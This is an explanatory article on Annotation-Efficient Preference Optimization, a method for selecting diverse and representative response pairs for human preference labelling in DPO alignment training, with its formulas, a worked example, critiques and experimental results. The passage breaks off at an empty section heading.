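# Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO): Yuu Jinnai and Ukyo Honda's method for choosing which responses to label

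## What preference labels cost and what AEPO changes

Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO) is a method for choosing which of a language model's responses people should judge when the budget covers only a few judgements. It is used in alignment training, where developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that its responses match what people want. Much of this training uses preference data. A person reads two responses to the same instruction and marks the better one, and the model learns from thousands of these choices. Generating more responses costs almost nothing compared with paying people to judge them.

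A team with 6,400 instructions and a budget of two labels per instruction can collect 12,800 labels, where one label is one annotator's judgement of one response. That is enough to compare one pair of responses for each instruction. The simplest plan is to sample two responses from a model at random and have someone compare them. Under AEPO, the team samples many more, up to 128 in the published experiments, and a selection rule picks two that differ from each other and are typical of the whole set. The annotator sees only those two, so the other responses, up to 126 per instruction, use computing time but no labels.

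Yuu Jinnai and Ukyo Honda of CyberAgent, a company in Tokyo, first described AEPO in a May 2024 preprint, *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They published a revised version, *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, in November 2025 in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a conference on language processing. The revision added a test on Japanese commonsense morality and comparisons with two more selection methods. It also renamed half of the selection rule from "quality" to "representativeness". The formula stayed the same up to a constant, so both versions pick the same pair of responses. The new name is more accurate because the rule measures how close a response is to the other candidates, not how good it is.

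### Preference data and DPO

A preference dataset consists of triples, written (x, y_c, y_r). Each triple joins an instruction x to two responses: y_c, which the annotator chose, and y_r, which the annotator rejected. In the older way of using such a dataset, developers first train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses as a human judge might. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

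Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the penalised problem has a known best solution, which lets one write the reward of a response in terms of the language model's own probabilities plus a term that depends only on the instruction. They then assumed, with the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In that difference the instruction's term cancels. What remains is an objective that a developer can optimise directly on the triples, and it is the one that Jinnai and Honda use:

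$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D_p}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here D_p is the preference dataset, and 𝔼 is the average over its triples. π is the model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after instruction x. The reference model π_ref is the SFT model, which has had supervised fine-tuning on example responses but no preference training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close training keeps π to π_ref, and Jinnai and Honda set it to 0.1. The arg max selects the model π with the highest average, which is π_DPO.

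At the start, π equals π_ref, so both ratios are 1, the bracket inside σ is 0, and σ is 0.5, which favors neither response. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.139, and σ rises to about 0.535. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

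Only the two labelled responses enter this formula, so the choice of pair matters when a team can afford to label only one pair per instruction. If the two responses are identical, the log-ratios cancel and the label contributes nothing to training.

### Why pay people at all

A team short of money could have another language model judge the responses. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which also supplies the instructions for AEPO's main test, simulated annotators by prompting commercial models. This cost $6 per 1,000 judgements, a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers, whose comparisons therefore cost about 30 cents each. The basic GPT-4 judge agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%).

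More recent prices show at least as wide a gap between human and model labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying 8.3 cents per human label for hate speech in TikTok comments, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Human preference labels probably cost more than 8.3 cents, because comparing two long responses takes more work than sorting a short comment. Teams that buy from specialist vendors spend far more. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000.

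Jinnai and Honda argue that model judges are cheap but biased. They cite work that found ChatGPT aligned strongly with American culture and adapted less well to others, and other work that found even GPT-4's judgments were biased by the length, style and order of the two responses. People whose preferences a model represents badly may also have little preference data of their own, and Jinnai and Honda have these users in mind. Their example is commonsense morality in Japan, which requires annotators from the community itself.

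The 65% agreement rate does not really answer this argument, because an average over one pool of crowdworkers could hide a poor fit to any particular group. Buying more model labels does not help either. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and the human ones, and that difference stays the same size however many labels the judge produces. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have the reverse, and only the noise averages out over thousands of instructions.

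The practical importance of this is less clear. Lambert reports that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data in academic work, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. For general helpfulness in English, a team with a small budget might well do better with a model judge. The case for human labels is much stronger where the target group's preferences differ from the judge's. Even there, it assumes that human labels are the correct standard, an assumption Jinnai and Honda concede, though annotators make mistakes too. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) combines both sources by spending a limited human budget on selected comparisons, having a model label the rest, and training with DPO on all of them.

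### West-of-N and the fixed budget

For a team that can afford few human labels, Jinnai and Honda take three aims for the dataset from earlier research. The instructions should be many and varied, the responses to each instruction should differ from one another, and the responses should represent how the model in training behaves. A label on something the model would hardly ever write teaches it little about its usual output. Jinnai and Honda do not derive these aims, and the evidence that the aims matter for AEPO has to come from the experiments.

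Their main rival method is West-of-N, which does well on the responses and badly on the instructions. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, made the name from "Best-of-N" and "Worst-of-N". The procedure samples N responses to an instruction, judges all of them, and keeps the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. With R(x, y) for the judge's score of response y to instruction x,

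$$y_c = \arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} R(x,y), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} R(x,y).$$

The advantage is a pair with a wide gap in quality, which even an imperfect judge is likely to order correctly. Pace and colleagues proved that if the judge's preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, then as N grows the pair has the correct label with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

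Their judge, though, was a model trained on existing human preferences. It picked the best and worst of 64 responses, so no person had to read them, and the resulting pairs were used to train a better reward model. The gains were similar to those from adding the same quantity of human data. Jinnai and Honda turn West-of-N into a plan for using human labels, which its inventors did not propose, and its weakness in that role is partly a result of this change of purpose. It is still the natural comparison, because anyone with one good judge and plenty of candidates would think of it first.

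With |D| instructions and a fixed budget of 2|D| labels, West-of-N uses N labels on each instruction, so it covers only 2|D|/N of them. That is half the instructions when N = 4, a quarter when N = 8, and one in 64 when N = 128. At N = 128, the team with 6,400 instructions would train on 100 of them. Running West-of-128 on the full set would take 819,200 labels. At 15 cents a label (half of AlpacaFarm's price for a pair), that would cost about $123,000, compared with $1,920 for one pair per instruction.

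AEPO keeps all |D| instructions and labels k = 2 responses for each. Formally, it is West-of-N applied to a subset. The selection rule cuts the N candidates to k, the annotator judges those k, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses. If k equals N, AEPO is the same as West-of-N. If N is 2, both reduce to random sampling. With 128 candidates per instruction, AEPO doesn't guarantee that its pair contains the best and worst of them, but it covers 64 times as many instructions as West-of-128 with the same number of annotations.

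### Does it cost N units to label N responses?

This accounting assumes that the cost of labelling N responses is linear in N. Jinnai and Honda state this assumption and argue that it favours West-of-N, citing Sam Ganzfried's research on how ranking gets harder as the number of options rises. If they are right, the published comparison is less favourable to AEPO than one based on real labelling costs would be.

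In most of Jinnai and Honda's experiments, the assumption holds exactly. A reward model stands in for the annotator and scores each response separately, and the documentation for CyberAgentAILab's *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization* (2024), the method's code repository, equates the number of annotations with the number of reward-model queries per instruction. If people gave each response a mark from 1 to 5, the cost would also be roughly linear in the number of responses. But as Lambert notes, models are commonly trained on relative rankings, which are usually collected by asking people which response is better.

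Suppose the team buys comparisons. Jinnai and Honda do not count these, so the arithmetic here is not theirs. To find both the best and the worst of an even number N of responses, an annotator first compares them in N/2 separate pairs. The best response must be among the N/2 winners and the worst among the N/2 losers, and finding each takes N/2 − 1 more comparisons. The total is 3N/2 − 2, or ⌈3N/2⌉ − 2 if N may be odd, and no procedure can guarantee finding both in fewer. For N = 8, the total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

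| Method | Labels per instruction | Instructions covered by 12,800 labels | Comparisons per instruction | Instructions covered by 6,400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEPO, k = 2 | 2 | 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 |
| West-of-N, N = 4 | 4 | 3,200 | 4 | 1,600 |
| West-of-N, N = 8 | 8 | 1,600 | 10 | 640 |
| West-of-N, N = 128 | 128 | 100 | 190 | 33 |

Under AEPO, both budgets pay for exactly one comparison per instruction. When labels are priced by the comparison, West-of-N costs 3 − 4/N times as much as the linear assumption implies, or twice as much at N = 4, two and a half times at N = 8 and nearly three times at N = 128. The cost would probably be higher with real annotators, because this count assumes that all their answers are consistent with each other. When two people agree on only about two pairs in three, one unusual judgment in the first round can eliminate the response that most annotators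 would have ranked first, and guarding against that means paying for repeated comparisons.

The linear assumption, that annotation cost is proportional to the number of responses, could count slightly against West-of-N when lists are short and instructions are long. Annotators can rank several responses on one sheet, which saves them from rereading the instruction for each comparison. They did this for OpenAI's InstructGPT, ranking between four and nine outputs per prompt, according to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of university lecture slides. If reading the instruction takes as long as reading one response, a pair takes three units of reading and a sheet of four takes five. The budget for 6,400 pairs would then cover 3,840 instructions at N = 4, compared with 3,200 under the linear assumption. This holds only if the ranking itself adds little to the reading, which is hard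 to believe for eight long responses and even less plausible for 128.

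## How to choose the two responses to label

AEPO picks two of the N candidate responses before anyone has judged them, so it bases the choice only on how similar the candidates are to one another.

### The procedure

For each instruction, a team following Jinnai and Honda's algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Sample N candidate responses from a language model, normally the one in training.
2. Turn each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers, using a sentence encoder. This is a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
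3. Compute the cosine distance d between every two embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.
4. Score every possible pair of candidates. With N = 128 there are 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 pairs.
5. Ask the annotator which response in the best-scoring pair is better, and store the two as chosen and rejected.

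The team then trains the model on all the stored pairs with DPO. The score in step 4 is

$$\text{score}(y_1,y_2)=\lambda\,d(y_1,y_2)-\bar d(y_1)-\bar d(y_2),\qquad \bar d(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'\in Y_{\text{cand}}}d(y,y').$$

Here Y_cand is the set of N candidates, and d̄(y) is the average distance from y to all of them, including its zero distance to itself. The first term measures diversity. The two average distances measure representativeness and are subtracted because a representative response has a small average distance. The weight λ sets how much diversity counts, and at λ = 0 only representativeness counts.

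Jinnai and Honda write the representativeness term in two ways, and the first has an extra minus sign that would reward responses for being far from the others. The formula above follows the second.

### An example with five candidates

Suppose a model writes five responses to one instruction. A and B are near-duplicates, C and D depart from them in different directions, and E is an outlier. These are the distances, invented for the example:

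| | A | B | C | D | E | Average (sum ÷ 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.380 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.384 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.524 |

At λ = 1, the pair C and D scores 0.60 − 0.380 − 0.384 = −0.164. The next table gives the scores at the four values of λ that Jinnai and Honda tried, with the winner in bold. It leaves out B's pairs with C, D and E because they score the same as A's.

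| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | **−0.500** | −0.475 | −0.450 | −0.400 |
| A, C | −0.630 | −0.480 | −0.330 | −0.030 |
| A, D | −0.634 | −0.484 | −0.334 | −0.034 |
| A, E | −0.774 | −0.474 | −0.174 | 0.426 |
| C, D | −0.764 | **−0.464** | **−0.164** | 0.436 |
| C, E | −0.904 | −0.554 | −0.204 | 0.496 |
| D, E | −0.908 | −0.548 | −0.188 | **0.532** |

With no weight on diversity, the rule picks the two near-duplicates, and an annotator's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing. It picks C and D when λ is between 0.48 and 1.2. Above 1.2, it picks D and the outlier E because they are the farthest apart. The margins are small, with C and D scoring only 0.01 higher than A and E at λ = 1, so a slightly different encoder could change which pair the annotator sees.

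### What the rule favours

A little algebra makes the behaviour easier to predict. Jinnai and Honda do not include this derivation, and it holds only for cosine distance. Scale each embedding to length 1 and call it e, and let m be the mean of all N embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is then their dot product, and the average distance from a response to all the candidates is 1 − e·m. Substituting both into the score gives

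$$\text{score}(y_1,y_2)=(e_1+e_2)\cdot m-\lambda\,e_1\cdot e_2+(\lambda-2).$$

The last bracket is the same for every pair, so it has no effect on the choice. At λ = 1, the rest can be rewritten as

$$(e_1+e_2)\cdot m-e_1\cdot e_2=\lVert m\rVert^2-(e_1-m)\cdot(e_2-m).$$

Since m is fixed, the chosen pair has the most negative value of (e₁ − m)·(e₂ − m). Its two responses lie on opposite sides of the average, and the value becomes more negative as they move farther from it. In the example, the value is about −0.194 for C and D, −0.184 for A and E, and +0.092 for A and B.

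The same substitution works for any λ above zero. If s is the midpoint of e₁ and e₂, the score equals −2λ‖s − m/(2λ)‖² plus a constant, so the rule picks the pair whose midpoint is closest to m/(2λ). At λ = 0.5 this target is m, the average of all the candidates. At λ = 1 it is halfway from m to the origin, and at λ = 2 it is three-quarters of the way. Two unit vectors have a midpoint near the origin only if they point in very different directions, so a larger λ gives a more contrasting pair.

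"Representative" therefore describes the pair, not necessarily either response in it. C and D are both less typical than A and B, but AEPO selects them because their differences from the average roughly cancel out. It can select an odd response in the same way if another candidate lies on the opposite side of the average.

### Where the formula comes from

The rule comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a way to generate text in which a system samples many outputs, measures how similar each is to the rest, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. This works well in machine translation, where most samples are attempts to express the same meaning.

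The top k outputs by average similarity tend to be nearly the same sentence. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024) got almost duplicate translations when they selected outputs this way in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They added a penalty for similarity within the selected set, weighted by λ, and called the result diverse minimum Bayes risk decoding. AEPO uses the same objective to choose which responses to label.

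This history explains why the AEPO preprint called the representativeness term "quality". Jinnai and Honda reasoned that maximising average similarity produces high-quality text in translation, summarisation and image captioning, so it should find high-quality responses too. This reasoning is less convincing for open-ended instructions, because if most of a model's answers share a mistake, the most central answer will share it too.

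Jinnai and colleagues also proposed an alternative based on k-medoids clustering. It selects k outputs so that every candidate is close to at least one of them, regardless of its distance from the others. In the five-response example, it picks A (or B) to represent the main group, and E, the outlier. With A and E selected, the distances from B, C and D to the nearer of the two add up to 0.65. With C and D selected, the distances from A, B and E would add up to 1.30.

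### Two heuristics and how well they hold

In the 2025 paper, Jinnai and Honda justify the formula in a new way. They write that the labels on the selected responses should ideally let someone estimate every candidate's reward, meaning the score the annotator would give it. They offer two heuristics. Labels are more informative when the selected responses are close to the other candidates, because similar texts probably have similar rewards. Labels are also more informative when the selected responses are far from each other, because knowing which one the annotator preferred doesn't help to estimate the reward of a candidate that is equally close to both.

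AEPO does not make these estimates. DPO trains on the two labelled responses, and the team discards the other N − 2. The heuristics can still help indirectly if the trained model generalises from a labelled response to similar ones.

The first heuristic also depends on the encoder placing texts close together when people would judge them alike, which is hard when the texts involve negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested several encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, which AEPO uses. Given a sentence, a close paraphrase and a negated copy, all-mpnet-base-v2 placed the paraphrase closer to the original in 71.45% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test that mixed negation with antonyms and offered three options, it scored 31.32%, slightly below chance. Some newer encoders did much better on this test, and the best reached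 81.78%.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives one example with another encoder, SONAR. Two versions of a long sentence about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well" have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. An encoder like this could embed "this is morally wrong" and "this is not morally wrong" as near-duplicates, although an annotator would probably care more about that difference than any other.

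Most of the AEPO experiments replace human annotators with reward models, which can also be unreliable. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) showed that such models are sensitive to changes in wording that preserve the meaning. Paraphrasing the instructions and responses lowered a standard reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs by 5 percentage points on ordinary chat and by 11.8 on safety questions. Changing only the format of the final answer in mathematics problems could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Most rankings survived paraphrasing, so reward models are still a reasonable approximation of human annotators, but a weak one where a small change in the text reverses the judgement.

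A more basic problem with the second heuristic is that two responses can be far apart even when the other candidates are about equally close to both. Jinnai and Honda want the gap |d(y, y₁) − d(y, y₂)| to be large for the other candidates y, so that each is clearly closer to one selected response. They conclude that the selected responses should be far apart because, if d obeys the triangle inequality, the gap can never exceed d(y₁, y₂). This upper bound allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. C and D are 0.60 apart, yet A and B are each as far from C as from D, and E's two distances differ by only 0.02. A and E are also 0.60 apart, and they separate B, C and D with gaps of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.42. On the paper's own reasoning, A and E are the better pair to label, but the rule picks C and D at λ = 1.

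The inequality that Jinnai and Honda print also contains a mistake. Its left side adds up the gaps over all N candidates, but the right side has no matching factor of N. For C and D the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.60, so the inequality already fails with five candidates. Multiplying the right side by N/k, here 5/2, fixes this if the triangle inequality holds, but cosine distance does not always satisfy it. For example, three embeddings at 0°, 45° and 90° have distances of about 0.29, 0.29 and 1, and the two short distances add up to less than the long one. Jinnai and Honda call their argument an intuitive explanation, not a theoretical guarantee.

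A stricter argument would assume that two responses at distance d differ in reward by at most L × d, for some constant L. The error in guessing a candidate's reward from its nearest labelled neighbour is then at most L times the distance between them. Minimising the sum of these limits over all candidates leads to the k-medoids rule, not to AEPO's average distance.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, took a similar route with a different assumption. They supposed that if training pushes the probability of one response to zero, the probability of a response at distance d cannot stay above L × d. To choose which responses to train against, they then minimised

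$$\sum_{i} w_i \min_{j\in S}\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert,\qquad w_i=\exp(\bar r-r_i),$$

where S is the selected set, r_i is the reward of response i and r̄ is the mean reward. The weight w_i is larger for bad responses, so the selected set lies close to as many of them as possible. The assumption is explicit, and a researcher could test it. However, the method needs a reward for every candidate before it selects anything, which would use up the human labels that AEPO is designed to save.

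### Settings, software and cost

Jinnai and Honda sample candidates at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and use nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which limits each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Looser sampling would make the candidates more varied, but would probably also produce more outliers.

Jinnai and Honda also tried replacing cosine distance with 1 minus BLEU or 1 minus BLEURT-20. BLEU measures shared word sequences, and BLEURT-20 is a similarity score from a trained model. AEPO beat random selection with both distances. Embeddings are more practical because the encoder needs to process each of the 128 responses only once, while BLEURT has to compare the texts in pairs, which takes at least 8,128 comparisons per instruction.

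A computer can easily check every pair, but larger sets are harder. There are 10,668,000 ways to choose four responses from 128. For larger sets, Jinnai and Honda suggest a greedy search, which adds one response at a time, always the one that raises the score most. Choosing four this way takes only 506 checks. In earlier work on decoding, Jinnai and colleagues noted that greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if λ is small enough, and slightly less otherwise. It can still miss the best set. In the example at λ = 1, it would start with A or B, the most central responses, then add E, and never check C and D together.

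CyberAgentAILab distributes the method as a Python package called aepo. The input is a table with one column for the instruction and the remaining columns for responses the team has already generated. The package comes with a sample file of 128 responses to each AlpacaFarm instruction, and the basic command reads:

`aepo dataset/alpaca_samples.csv --num_responses 8 --num_annotations 2 --num_instructions 10`

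Here `num_responses` is N and `num_annotations` is k. The documentation for CyberAgent AI Lab's *aepo package* also lists options for the similarity measure, the reward model and λ (`diversity_penalty`). Another option reuses a saved similarity matrix, so a team can try several values of λ without recomputing the matrix. None of the listed options sends pairs to human annotators, but a team that can collect human labels could show people the selected pairs and ignore the reward model's labels.

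Jinnai and Honda needed about 49 hours on an NVIDIA A2, a small GPU, to select responses for the training data of all their datasets at N = 128. This excludes the time to generate the responses, which they did on a much more powerful A100. Two of the datasets alone contain 10,800 instructions, so selection took at most about 16 seconds per instruction on average. One DPO training run took 50 to 55 minutes on the A100.

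### What the selected pairs look like

Jinnai and Honda print the pairs selected for four instructions. Some problems are easy to see in these pairs, but four examples are too few to show how common the problems are.

One instruction is to paraphrase a sentence about a long spell of cold weather. At λ = 0 the chosen and rejected responses are both "For an extended period of time, the weather has been extremely cold." The annotator has used two labels on a pair that DPO can't learn from. This happens whenever the model produces its most central response twice, because an exact copy is just as central as the original. At λ = 1 the rule picks two different paraphrases.

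A second instruction asks for two paraphrases of "He went to the store". At λ = 1, the rejected response starts with a trip to the store for supplies, then goes off task with lines such as "Could you please provide me with some groceries from the store?" The chosen response is on task but stilted, replacing the store with "the destination". An annotator could easily compare these responses, and the model may learn not to ramble. But it learns little about the difference between a good paraphrase and an adequate one, which random sampling or West-of-N might have taught it.

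The other two instructions come from the Japanese morality test, where the model has to decide whether an act is wrong. One concerns serving drinks to important customers in used cups, which the human annotators considered wrong. At λ = 1 the rule picks one response that calls this a moral error and another that treats it only as a matter of business etiquette. Diversity works as it should here, because the two responses disagree about whether the act is morally wrong, and the correct one is labelled as better.

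The last instruction is about drinking your own coffee in a café, which the annotators also considered wrong. At λ = 0.5, both selected responses excuse it. At λ = 1, the chosen response is a long discussion concluding that it is probably not unlawful, and the rejected one says there is too little information to decide. In both pairs, the model learns to prefer a wrong answer whichever response is labeled as better. The West-of-8 pair for this instruction includes a better candidate, which calls the act unlawful. AEPO did not select it, and the labeling model marked it as rejected in the West-of-8 pair.

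## What the experiments found at equal label budgets

Jinnai and Honda tested whether AEPO's selection rule helps on average by comparing models trained on pairs chosen by AEPO and by rival methods, with the same number of labels for each method.

Jinnai and Honda's main model is Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning. It generates 128 candidate responses per instruction, and DPO then trains it on the labelled pairs for three passes through the data. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA adds a correction BA to an m × n weight matrix, where B is m × r and A is r × n, and trains only B and A. At their main setting, rank r = 64, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16.8 million weights gets about half a million trainable ones.

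OASST, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, stands in for the human annotator, and two other reward models, Eurus and PairRM, evaluate the trained models. The evaluators are separate because a model trained on OASST's labels could score well with OASST by learning its quirks. Jinnai and Honda acknowledge the lack of direct human judgements as a limitation. Using OASST probably makes the labels less noisy than human annotators' would be, since it gives the same response the same score every time.

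### AlpacaFarm

Besides random pairs and West-of-N, Jinnai and Honda test two methods from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. Coreset selection looks for the pair Y that minimises

$$\max_{y\in Y_{\text{cand}}}\ \min_{y'\in Y} d(y,y'),$$

which is the distance from the worst-covered candidate to the nearer of the two selected responses. The search is greedy: after a first response, it adds the one farthest from it. With 128 candidates, the pair is therefore likely to include an outlier. Perplexity selection takes the responses with the highest and lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. It needs no encoder, but it ignores what the responses mean.

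The table gives win rates against the SFT model, averaged over three runs, so 50% means no improvement. Every method uses 2|D| labels.

| Method | Instructions used | Eurus win rate (%) | PairRM win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, p = 0.8 | all | 57.9 | 56.2 |
| Random pairs, p = 0.9 | all | 57.1 | 55.5 |
| Random pairs, p = 1.0 | all | 57.5 | 56.2 |
| West-of-N, N = 4 | 1/2 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
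| West-of-N, N = 8 | 1/4 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| West-of-N, N = 128 | 1/64 | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| Coreset | all | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| Perplexity | all | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | all | 55.3 | 54.9 |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | all | 60.3 | 56.4 |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | all | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| AEPO, λ = 2 | all | 59.8 | 57.4 |

With Eurus as the judge, AEPO at λ = 1 gains 3.2 points over random pairs sampled in the same way (p = 0.9) and 2.1 points over the best version of West-of-N. The gain is much smaller with PairRM as the judge. AEPO at λ = 1 then leads West-of-4 by 0.4 points, and at λ = 0.5 it falls slightly behind both West-of-4 and coreset selection. Jinnai and Honda also had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 10, and they report the same overall pattern as with Eurus.

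Win rates typically varied by a point or less between training runs, but that spread doesn't include the error from the choice of test instructions. AlpacaFarm has 805 of them, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Part of this error cancels when two methods answer the same instructions, but Jinnai and Honda report no paired test that would show how much. AEPO probably beats random pairs here, since its win rate under Eurus is higher at all three positive values of λ. The 0.4-point difference under PairRM could easily be chance.

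At λ = 0, where the rule tends to pick near-duplicates, the trained model does worse than one trained on random pairs. Jinnai and Honda conclude that diversity and representativeness both matter, but the evidence for representativeness is weaker. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the score by half a point on Eurus and raises it by 0.4 on PairRM, and they did not test a rule that maximises diversity alone. The best evidence for representativeness is that coreset selection, which also spreads its two responses apart but tends to pick an outlier, scores 2.6 points lower than AEPO on Eurus.

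West-of-4 does slightly better than random pairs even though it uses half the instructions. Song, Yu and colleagues similarly found, in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, that more responses to fewer prompts worked better than many prompts. The West-of-4 result also weakens one argument for AEPO, because dropping half the instructions seems to do little harm. West-of-N loses most of its improvement over the SFT model only at N = 128, when one instruction in 64 is left.

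### What the gain is worth in labels

Jinnai and Honda also ran West-of-N on all the AlpacaFarm instructions with increasing numbers of labels. The Eurus win rate rose from 57.1% with random pairs (2|D| labels) to 61.4% with 4|D| labels and 67.2% with 8|D|. AEPO reaches 60.3% with 2|D| labels, which suggests that West-of-N would need between 2|D| and 4|D| to match it.

A straight line between the first two results suggests that West-of-N would need about 3.5|D| labels to match AEPO. The estimate with PairRM is lower, at 2.8|D|, because West-of-4 on the full set scores 59.3% there and AEPO only 57.0%. Eurus's average reward gives the estimate most favourable to AEPO, almost exactly 4|D|, with AEPO scoring 1,105.0 and West-of-4 scoring 1,105.6. On these estimates, AEPO would save about 30% to 50% of the labels. A team with 6,400 instructions would need about 18,000 to 25,600 labels with West-of-N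 to match AEPO with 12,800. The saving would be larger for a team that pays by the comparison.

These estimates are rough. The results for 4|D| and 8|D| come from single runs, and the win rate falls 2.5 points to 64.7% when the labels double from 8|D| to 16|D|, then rises to 67.3% at 128|D|. That drop suggests that a single run can be off by as much as AEPO's advantage. Even so, West-of-8 is clearly the better choice for a team that can afford eight labels per instruction, because it gains almost seven more points than AEPO with two.

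### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The gains are largest on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about being helpful and avoiding harm. Jinnai and Honda trained on 5,000 instructions of each kind and tested on 1,000 of each. All methods in the next table use 2|D| labels except the last, which uses 64 times as many.

| Method | Helpfulness, Eurus (%) | Helpfulness, PairRM (%) | Harmlessness, Eurus (%) | Harmlessness, PairRM (%) |
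|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, p = 0.9 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| West-of-N, N = 4 | 62.1 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| West-of-N, N = 8 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| AEPO, λ = 2 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| West-of-N, N = 128, 128\|D\| labels | 65.3 | 61.4 | 72.5 | 68.3 |

At λ = 0.5, AEPO beats the best equal-budget rival by 5 points on helpfulness and almost 11 on harmlessness when scored by Eurus. The leads are again much smaller when scored by PairRM, at 1.1 and 2.0 points. AEPO's PairRM scores on helpfulness are also lower than those of random pairs at λ = 1 and λ = 2.

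The effect of λ is harder to explain. Jinnai and Honda write that λ = 1 is a good choice throughout their experiments, but admit that they have no way to find the best value for a new dataset. Yet λ = 1 has the lowest Eurus score of the three settings on both halves of hh-rlhf. On helpfulness, it also scores below West-of-8, although they state that AEPO beats the baselines on all three datasets unless λ is 0. If λ trades off two useful properties, one would expect performance to peak at some value and decline on either side, but on both halves it is lowest at the middle setting.

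In the 2024 preprint, Jinnai and Honda tested only λ = 1 on hh-rlhf. The later version adds results for λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, while the figures for λ = 1, random pairs, West-of-4 and West-of-8 are the same in both versions. If anything else in the set-up changed between the two rounds of training, part of the large gain could come from that change. The paper doesn't mention one, and λ = 1 may simply suit these data badly. Rerunning all the methods together would show which explanation is right.

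In the preprint, West-of-8 beat AEPO on helpfulness. Jinnai and Honda suggested this was because a model can learn helpfulness from a few excellent responses but needs many varied ones to learn harmlessness. That explanation fits poorly with the 2025 results, where AEPO at λ = 0.5 wins on helpfulness with varied responses to every instruction.

At λ = 0.5, AEPO beats West-of-128 on the full set, despite using one label for every 64 that West-of-128 uses. Jinnai and Honda suspect that overoptimisation explains this. Among 128 responses, the one that OASST scores highest may be degenerate text that scores well because of an error in the reward model. AEPO is less vulnerable to this because OASST scores only two responses, which AEPO has already selected by other criteria.

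This is plausible, but the results don't show the usual sign of overoptimisation, which is that a model should score well with the reward model it has overfitted to and badly with others. On helpfulness, the West-of-128 model has an average OASST score of 5.19, almost the same as the model trained on random pairs (5.18) and lower than AEPO's 5.26. On AlpacaFarm, West-of-128 with all its labels beats AEPO by 7 points. Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to human annotators, who would probably not prefer degenerate text.

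### Changes to the training set-up

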